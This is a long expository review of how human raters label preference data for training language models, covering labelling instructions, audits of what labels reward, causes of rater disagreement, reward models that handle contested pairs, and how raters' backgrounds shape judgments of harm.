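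An instruction can also have effects its writers didn't intend. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told labelers to reward humility about what the model knew, and the finished model sometimes answered a simple question by listing several possible answers when one was clearly right. They suspect that labelers favored hedged answers and the reward model learned this from them, but they didn't test this explanation. To save money, they had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so they usually couldn't see whether a second labeler would have applied the instruction the same way.

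### What developers have disclosed since

Later reports contain much less of this detail. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions about who chose the goals, how the company selected and trained raters, and what it did with their labels. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found nothing further about how OpenAI hired or prepared its labelers. On human preferences for the first Gemma model, Google said only that it had collected pairs from human raters.

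Some documents give more detail. For Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's team listed conciseness as a separate labelling criterion alongside helpfulness and relevance, which would give a rater a stated reason to choose "Paris." For Llama 2, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and asked annotators how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. Many developers discard this information, but Meta used it to train the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was strong. By Llama 3, models had generated most of the data Meta used after the initial training stage.

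Chalkidis concludes that the developers in every project he examined most likely chose the goals on their company's behalf, and in half of the projects the documentation doesn't say so. He found that raters still had substantial discretion within the limits of the guidelines and training. They could also ask for help with difficult cases. Anthropic discussed these with its regular workers over Slack, and OpenAI answered questions in a shared chat room. Decisions made in such conversations can become part of the criterion without appearing in the published instructions.

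In the news report *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Later that month, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, he reported that the company had thousands of contractors and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Labels made this way may record a model's judgment even though they appear to record a person's.

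Microsoft's contractors compare pairs of edited images, according to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site 404 Media. They consider whether each edit follows the user's instructions, preserves what should stay the same and is free of visible flaws. They also judge "overall quality", which leaves them to decide how much weight to give each of the other criteria.

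In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examine OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and argue that RLHF combines two older practices, survey research and content moderation. A company collects, filters and combines people's judgments, as in a survey, and the result determines what a system may produce, as in moderation. The researchers find that these projects fall short of accepted survey standards, for example in defining the population whose views they represent and in establishing that a question measures what it is supposed to. The projects also build moderation rules so deeply into the model that outsiders have difficulty examining them.

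OpenAI's screening test shows why combining content moderation with a survey causes trouble, since selecting people who agree with the staff suits moderation but not a survey. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that the resulting preferences are far more constrained than the phrase "human preferences" implies, because the company tells raters in advance how to interpret good behavior and then filters out or merges their disagreements. This fits InstructGPT better than it fits Anthropic's 2022 project, which gave workers more freedom.

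### Inferring criteria from labels

When the instructions are unavailable, or raters may not have followed them, researchers can infer from the labels what raters preferred. Early audits tested for a trait that the researchers already suspected raters of rewarding, such as sycophancy (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) or overconfidence (Zhou and colleagues, 2024). This approach can't find preferences that nobody thought to test for.

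*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) uses a language model to propose the criteria. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a set of principles and a model uses them to judge answers. Findeis instead starts with the judgments and searches for a short set of principles that would let a model reproduce them. The tests used human labels and also artificial labels made from known principles, so that the right answer was available for the artificial ones. More than one set of principles may fit the same labels. For example, "choose the more informative answer" and "choose the longer answer" would both reproduce the label on the Paris pair.

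Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, instead extract traits from the differences between answers. Their method has three steps.

1. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. The result contains information about how the answers differ, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few recurring features. It has 32 features available and uses about four per pair. Because it can use so few, each feature tends to correspond to one common contrast, such as emojis in one answer and none in the other.

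2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the contrast in words. A second model then reads up to 300 other pairs and decides which answer shows the described trait more. The researchers keep the description only if these decisions match the feature's values better than chance would explain.

3. The researchers test whether each feature predicts the raters' choices, using logistic regression:

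P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γd)))

Here z is how much stronger the feature is in A than in B, d is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted to the labels. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, but it replaces the gap between two unexplained scores with a named feature and a difference in length. If β is 0.4 and the answers are otherwise evenly matched, an answer that is one standard deviation stronger in the feature wins about 60% of the time.

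Controlling for word count keeps a general preference for long answers from looking like a preference for whatever long answers tend to contain. It also means the main results leave out the preference for length, one of the assumptions most likely to affect the Paris pair. Movva and colleagues treat this control as optional, and features related to length appear when they remove it.

The first two steps establish, without using the labels, which preferences a dataset could reveal. This matters because raters can express a view only on differences they are shown. If both answers in every pair were just "Paris," the labels would contain nothing about whether raters like extra detail. The PRISM dataset, for example, uses answers from 21 models, and these answers vary in tone and in whether they engage with a sensitive question. The Community Alignment dataset uses one model that researchers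 prompted to express diverse values, so its answers vary more in content.

The extracted features accounted for about two-thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766. The remaining third presumably includes criteria that the method missed or couldn't describe. In the researchers' own comparison, the method still found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI.

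### What the labels rewarded

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They concentrated on Community Alignment and four others. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's 2022 labels, and PRISM contains conversations in which participants were encouraged to raise contentious subjects. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and the Reddit data comes from users' reactions to one another's replies. The table shows how many percentage points each trait added to or subtracted from an answer's predicted chance of winning, with length held constant.

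| Dataset | Trait | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
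| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Anthropic's instructions help to interpret the first two rows. They discouraged unnecessary questions, so workers who rewarded direct advice may have been following them. The dislike of uncertainty is harder to classify, because the feature combines uncertainty with deflection. The instructions praised humble answers, but they also ranked an answer that stopped at "I can't help" below one that also offered something useful. The feature therefore doesn't show whether workers went against their instructions.

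Models can learn the pattern in either case. Zhou and colleagues found that training on HH-RLHF increased overconfidence, as Movva and colleagues note. Bai and colleagues had already seen something similar in their own reward model. They tested it on two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was a fluent explanation containing errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. It had trained only on answers from other models, though, so the unfamiliar style of human writing may have contributed to the mistake. OpenAI never published the InstructGPT labels, so outsiders cannot check whether they reward hedging, as its researchers suspected.

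To compare tastes across datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same traits in 10,000 pairs of responses from each. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely among Anthropic's paid workers. An informal tone did well on LMArena and badly in PRISM. Reddit users may have a different sense of humor from crowdworkers, but they can also upvote a reply just for being funny, whereas Anthropic instructed its workers to consider whether a response was a thoughtful attempt to help.

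The same caution applies to refusals. The LMArena answers with the strongest refusal feature were mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other, less safe answer. But in HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. The same person could plausibly produce both patterns, because the tasks differed. LMArena visitors vote on answers to their own requests, so someone who asks for forbidden material has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal. Anthropic's red-teaming workers also tried to obtain harmful material, but their job was then to identify the more harmful reply.

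Developers often combine such datasets anyway. Meta, for instance, trained Llama 2's reward models on its own labels, Anthropic's labels, and data from Reddit and Stack Exchange. A standard reward model cannot represent that annotators preferred jokes in one setting and rejected them in another, so Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the finished model unpredictably.

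### Why a predictor may not be the rater's reason

The largest effect in the table is the Community Alignment raters' dislike of answers that brought up environmental sustainability. They were probably penalizing irrelevance. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Opposition to sustainability itself is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

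Logistic regression can't separate the two explanations, because it only finds traits that accompany a choice. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure any of their features caused the raters' preferences. An experiment could test this by adding a trait to an answer and leaving the rest unchanged, as some later studies of confident wording do.

Raters' own explanations provide a partial check on the audit. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and the researchers had a language model compare 5,000 of these notes with the features present in each pair. The note matched at least one feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from those that were absent. The features therefore have some connection to reasons that raters recognize, but about 40% of the notes matched none of them. Some of those notes were too short or vague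 to match, and people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. Raters are especially unlikely to mention an assumption they have never noticed, so a missing match doesn't prove that the audit was wrong.

A reward model can learn a pattern in the labels whatever the raters' reasons were. If it learns from Community Alignment that responses about sustainability lose, it may score them lower even when a user asks about the subject. Movva and colleagues corrected one such pattern by reversing up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which voters had rejected a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. When trained on the changed labels, it picked the safe answer in 46.2%, with no loss on tests of other abilities. The researchers didn't need to know why people had voted as they did, but they had to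 decide that the model shouldn't learn this preference.

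## Why raters prefer different answers to the same prompt

Movva and colleagues could identify traits that won or lost across thousands of comparisons. But Anthropic's 2022 data has only one label per pair, so nobody can tell whether a second worker would have chosen the other answer. In some newer datasets, several people judge the same pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined why raters disagreed in two of these datasets and concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

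### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators, from a pool of 189 on the recruitment site Prolific, compared each pair. They chose an answer or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant.

NVIDIA built the HelpSteer2 dataset with about 1,000 US workers. It has about 12,000 pairs of answers, with three to five raters per pair. The raters scored the helpfulness of each answer separately, on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

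A pair of answers counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. For example, a pair would count if three raters slightly preferred one answer and a fourth significantly preferred the other, but not if four raters split evenly and all had only slight preferences.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
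| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The higher rate in MultiPref doesn't mean its raters had more varied tastes, because separate scores can hide a preference. A rater may give both answers a 4 and still like one better. HelpSteer2's raters also compared the two answers directly in the same task, though NVIDIA released those comparisons only later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

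### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. The percentages for the causes add up to about 160 because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause | What the raters may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
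| Underspecified task | Which of several valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists and headings, and how | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
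| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to carry out the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Earlier research found that raters favor long answers on average, but the verbosity row shows that individuals often want different lengths. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. The results in the refusal rows depend heavily on the choice of prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2's prompts come mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

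In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one answer, the assistant introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displays the program's command prompt and asks, "Now what?" A rater who takes "pretend" to mean "speak in character" has reason to choose the first answer. The second suits a rater who assumes the user wants to type commands and see what a real database would return. This rater has probably used a database. To someone who never has, the command prompt may look like a failure to answer.

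In one MultiPref pair, the user has overheard "Schrodinger's cat" and wants an explanation. One answer describes a thought experiment about "a problem with the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics". The other mentions the "seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics". A rater who imagines a reader who knows no physics will probably find the first too technical, but a rater who imagines a science student may value its precision. As with the Paris pair, both raters may want an explanation that suits the reader but have different readers in mind.

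### Checking the causes against raters' own reasons

These assumptions are guesses, because Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes by comparing the answers and didn't ask the raters. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a researcher looking for a reason for disagreement can often point to length. Zhang and colleagues did not report a stronger test, which would apply the same list of causes to pairs on which raters agreed. If those pairs differed in length just as often, length would explain little of the disagreement.

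The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes of raters' disagreements. Kappa, which counted two researchers as agreeing only if they picked exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62.

Another group recorded raters' reasons as they worked. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 of Anthropic's pairs and note their criteria. The researchers used the notes to classify the pairs with low agreement:

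| Source of low agreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% |
| Different criteria | 29% |
| Subjective request with too little context | 28% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 4% |
| Mislabelling | 2% |

Raters disagree most often because they have different thresholds, a cause missing from the list of ten. In one pair, someone new to a city asks how to meet people. One answer offers to find a service that can help, and the other recounts academic studies of friendship and job-hunting. A demanding rater might reject both answers, while a lenient one might find the first slightly useful. The two raters may want the same thing from an answer but require different amounts of it, and a researcher couldn't see this difference by comparing the answers.

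*Diverging Preferences* mostly attributes disagreement to features of prompts and answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, separates factors in the data, the task and the annotator, and notes that they interact. For instance, a vague prompt divides raters only if they make different assumptions about what it leaves out. The laboratory's notes give better evidence about the raters themselves, but these three raters knew the dataset and the research field well, and crowdworkers may have other reasons for their preferences.

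NVIDIA's hired raters also wrote explanations for their choices between HelpSteer2 answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had a language model classify 6,618 of these explanations, one per pair. About 61% discussed correctness or completeness and 24% discussed length. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found errors in 24% of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs and differences over length in 44%.

The two results can both be right, because NVIDIA had removed the most contested pairs before analysing the explanations. Raters may mostly agree when one answer is plainly wrong and choose by length when neither is. The guidelines ranked instruction-following first and correctness second, which may also have influenced the explanations. A rater who simply liked the longer answer might have called it more complete. NVIDIA's full collection of 24,698 explanations covers pairs with no overall winner, so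 researchers could compare what opposing raters wrote about the same answers.

A small study of fiction suggests that people can notice the same qualities and still choose differently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators rated stories on several qualities and gave overall preferences. Two annotators' preferences depended mostly on engagement and authenticity, while two others' depended on many qualities. The researchers consider these groupings exploratory because the study had only seven annotators.

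### How much could be error or carelessness?

Even a low error rate can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and all raters would recognize it with enough care, but each rater picks the worse one 10% of the time. Four raters will then disagree on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), and three will disagree on 27%. These figures are close to the 39% and 24% in *Diverging Preferences*.

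The kappas fit this explanation less well. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, raters who chose wrongly 10% of the time would have a kappa of 0.64. They would have to choose wrongly about 24% of the time to produce MultiPref's kappa of 0.268. This comparison is rough, because MultiPref's raters could also record ties and degrees of preference.

NVIDIA originally treated much of the disagreement as noise. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified difficult cases, added reviews and removed raters whom the vendor distrusted or who often disagreed with others. They also kept only the three most similar ratings for each answer. Dropping the samples on which raters still differed widely raised kappa to 0.791. In total, they discarded about half the annotations.

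Some of this improvement probably came from removing careless work. But discarding dissenting labels raises agreement whatever the reason for the dissent, and an annotator who consistently prefers short answers can look untrustworthy if most colleagues like long ones. The HelpSteer2 team accepted that some differences reflected individual preference, so they allowed ratings to differ by up to two points. Three of its members later co-wrote *Diverging Preferences*, which analyzed the excluded disagreements.

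Filtering also seemed to help the reward model. The model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a standard test. The score fell to 92.7 when the researchers kept the pairs with the widest disagreement, and to 92.3 when they also used every rater's label. But each RewardBench question pairs an answer its designers consider better with a worse one, such as correct code with incorrect code. Learning a rater's taste for short answers would do little to raise the score on such a test, even if that taste is stable.

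The laboratory's relabelling is more direct evidence of error. A majority of the three relabellers reversed the original label in 25% of pairs and judged both answers bad in another 25%. Anthropic's workers had no "both are bad" option, so some of their labels may have been arbitrary. The 2% figure for mislabelling covers only pairs on which the relabellers disagreed with one another, so it doesn't measure how often the original workers erred.

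Even an apparent mistake can involve an assumption. Yeh and colleagues describe a user who says board games are a great idea for a date and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The original worker chose an answer that offered to create a custom board game over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. The researchers call this choice a clear error, but the worker may have taken "others" to mean other board games.

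Careless raters should disagree on easy pairs as well as hard ones. The seven annotators in the story study all agreed on three pairs where the difference in quality was clear. Seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 64, so this is modest evidence that the annotators were paying attention. On close calls, raters may disagree partly because each person's own judgments are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days. They favored the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

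### What reward models do with contested pairs

A majority vote gives a 3–1 split the same label as a unanimous choice. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on these combined labels and on each rater's label separately, then tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each dataset. The models favored one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed.

One model, which predicted helpfulness scores from HelpSteer2's combined labels, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. For contested pairs, the average gap was 1.22, about halfway between those figures. It rose to 1.34 when some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, although a confident score is least appropriate for those pairs.

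A small gap is ambiguous in any case, since it could mean that everyone finds the answers equally good or that raters are sharply divided. The researchers therefore trained models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two answers then follows a normal distribution:

rA − rB ~ Normal(μA − μB, σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

The correlation ρ accounts for a rater's tendency to score similar answers alike. During training, the researchers set ρ higher when more raters called the pair a tie. They counted a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 in either direction as a significant preference.

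Suppose two pairs of answers have an average difference of zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer one answer and 23% the other. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares are close to the actual shares of raters who gave each label.

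The researchers used AUROC to measure how well models could detect contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 0.615 for the model with means and standard deviations. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.489 to 0.648 for a related model that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5.

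Both gains are about 0.16, but the better models would still rank the two pairs wrongly more than a third of the time. On MultiPref, the new model gained this ability without losing accuracy in predicting raters' choices (66% for both it and the ordinary model). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the approach further, training on the proportion of raters who chose each answer in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets.

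LLM judges pick a winner about as often when human raters disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, a widely used judging prompt produced a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. Judges can also favor one way of handling a vague request. In a separate test, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several possible meanings, but 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. A developer whose model asks first would therefore get a lower score, even though some users prefer that approach.

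### Disagreements that the available answers can't reveal

Labels can record raters' disagreements only over differences between the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that these answers are usually too alike. In their example, some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, but a model may offer only secular replies.

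In one study, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four answers. The researchers had chosen three of the answers to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. Most prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

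This figure may overstate how far people's settled values differ. Each person's score on a contrast was an average of perhaps seven choices, so even people choosing at random would get a spread of scores around the middle, where the real scores were concentrated. Recruiting more people wouldn't remove this problem, but asking each person more questions would reduce it.

To get more varied answers, the researchers had one model write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then tested whether training on more varied answers would teach models a chosen set of values, using an LLM judge to pick the answer closest to those values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers barely changed, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The judge preferred models fine-tuned on the varied answers over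 the original model about 70–90% of the time.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. They call it the first preference dataset in which several people judged the same prompts, though HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per answer a year earlier. NVIDIA initially released only those raters' combined scores. In Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, enough to distinguish an even split from a lone dissenter. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. Because the researchers deliberately made the answers different, the dataset's rate of disagreement wouldn't measure how often people disagree about ordinary answers.

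Forcing raters to choose between answers can also make them seem more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge each answer separately as acceptable or not and to give a written reason. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. The researchers attribute this to questions having more than one valid interpretation. For example, "Malaysia's independence" can mean Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963.

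The 79% is weak evidence for that explanation, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The case for distinct understandings therefore depends on the written reasons. But the high acceptance rate shows that a person who would choose one answer often has no objection to another, even though a preference label records the other as rejected.

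## How judgments of harm vary with raters' backgrounds

Disagreements about harm seem more likely to depend on raters' own lives than disagreements about length or format, which may arise because raters have different readers in mind. Someone who has often heard a slur may notice it in a reply that others read as banter. Few datasets record such experiences, so researchers usually record age, gender and race instead. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues describe these categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

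### DICES: 104 people judge the same conversations

When a team based mainly at Google built the DICES dataset, most annotation projects used three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. In the larger of the dataset's two parts, each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. Later researchers have relied more on the smaller part, in which 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations.

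The conversations came from people who had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political positions and breaches of content policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The team aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and white raters in each of three age groups. It later removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104.

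Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Google's safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. In 30% of the conversations, they chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. These experts also write guidelines for raters, so they may have applied company policy to replies that ordinary users would tolerate. Majority voting also widens the gap, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters consider unsafe still counts as safe.

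The team also measured how much members of each racial group agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed most by Krippendorff's alpha, but White raters agreed most by the share of the group that chose its most popular answer.

### Do groups agree more among themselves?

High agreement within a group doesn't show that the group has its own view of harm, because its members may agree just as well with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, therefore divided agreement within each group by agreement between the group and all other raters. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. These are some of their results for the 104 DICES raters:

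| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Both measures of agreement are versions of Krippendorff's alpha. On average, Asian women in this pool agreed more with people outside their group than with each other.

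To test whether such ratios could arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the figures. Race made a significant difference on its own, but age and gender did not. Combinations of race and gender produced larger differences. After the researchers corrected for the many tests they had run, only two of the alpha-based results for DICES remained significant: the ratio for white men, which was based on nine people, and the agreement between Latine women and everyone else.

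Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's cohesion to their tendency to answer "safe". These men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because alpha already discounts agreement that comes from a shared preference for one answer.

Even the most cohesive group in the table has an alpha of only 0.238, so its members often disagreed about what was unsafe. The rater categories that matter also change with the material. In a second dataset, about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. Age groups differed significantly in their ratings, as did most world regions. A developer who recruited raters by race and gender because of the DICES results could miss the differences that matter for another task.

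### PRISM: people choose their own topics

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked about their backgrounds and values. Participants then started their own conversations with language models, whereas DICES raters judged conversations that Google had selected. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

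The ratings record general preference, so a low score may mean that a reply was offensive or just dull. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good reply. In the survey, they mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, and the average score for its importance was 54.

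People's backgrounds influenced what they talked about. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. About 11% of the tested links between background and topic were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. These differences complicate comparisons of ratings, since a group may score a model lower because its members asked harder questions. The researchers therefore looked for almost identical prompts from different people, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

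The models' ranking also changed with participants' region. Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose seven places among participants from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among those from the United States. But rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a lot, so chance may account for some of these shifts.

### PluriHarms: 150 requests and 100 raters

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, returned to a fixed set of items and concentrated on borderline cases. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from completely benign to clearly harmful, then selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. Each of 100 US participants rated every selected request from 0 to 100, using their own values. As examples of the two ends of the scale, they saw a question about the weather in Seattle and a request for help with child trafficking.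 The participants judged only requests, so the results don't show how they would have rated a model's answers.

Disagreement was greatest for requests that the model had written to be moderately to quite harmful. One request that divided raters was about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. A rater who imagines that the request comes from a person in crisis has a much stronger reason to object than one who imagines a researcher.

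The researchers recorded ten demographic facts about each participant and measured their values, moral beliefs, empathy and familiarity with AI. Participants who had encountered more toxic behavior online, or who used social media more, tended to give higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

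Li and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in all 15,000 ratings each kind of information explained:

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| The rater's traits | 2.3% |
| The rater's traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
| Features of the request, such as the kind of harm it involves | 27.3% |

The low figures for traits partly reflect the study's design, in which requests ranged from harmless to appalling. Almost everyone scores a request about trafficking above one about the weather, and no fact about a rater could explain that difference. Traits would explain a larger share of the disagreement over a single request. The table leaves much of the variation unexplained. Some of it probably comes from raters being inconsistent, which researchers have since looked for in both PRISM and PluriHarms.

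A person's own earlier ratings were more informative than the group's average ratings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 100 of a participant's ratings and asked it to predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 points when it was given the group's averages instead. Part of this advantage may come from how people use the scale rather than from their ideas about harm. For example, if someone rarely gives a score above 60, the model can learn that from their earlier ratings.

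The researchers also had a language model write a summary of each person's values from the same ratings. GPT-4.1 made larger errors with these summaries (23.3 points) than with the ratings themselves (19.6 points). The ratings evidently contained patterns that the summaries missed, which could include assumptions that are hard to put into words and simple habits in using the scale.

### How well do demographics predict an individual's labels?

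Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this more directly. They used five datasets with a total of 2,614 US raters and 147,297 labels. One was the smaller part of DICES, and the others covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular rater would label a particular text. One version was given only the text. A second was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third was given the text and the rater's ID number, which let it connect the text with that person's other labels.

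When the researchers tested the model on new texts rated by people in its training data, demographic information improved its predictions, but the rater's identification number improved them far more. Adding demographics to the number helped little more. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. This was true for all five datasets.

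If the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge a text, that knowledge should have helped it predict the judgments of an older woman who wasn't in its training data. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to recognize individual raters. They compared raters who had a unique combination of age, gender, race and education with raters who had a common one. Demographic information helped mainly with the unique raters, because it was enough to identify them individually.

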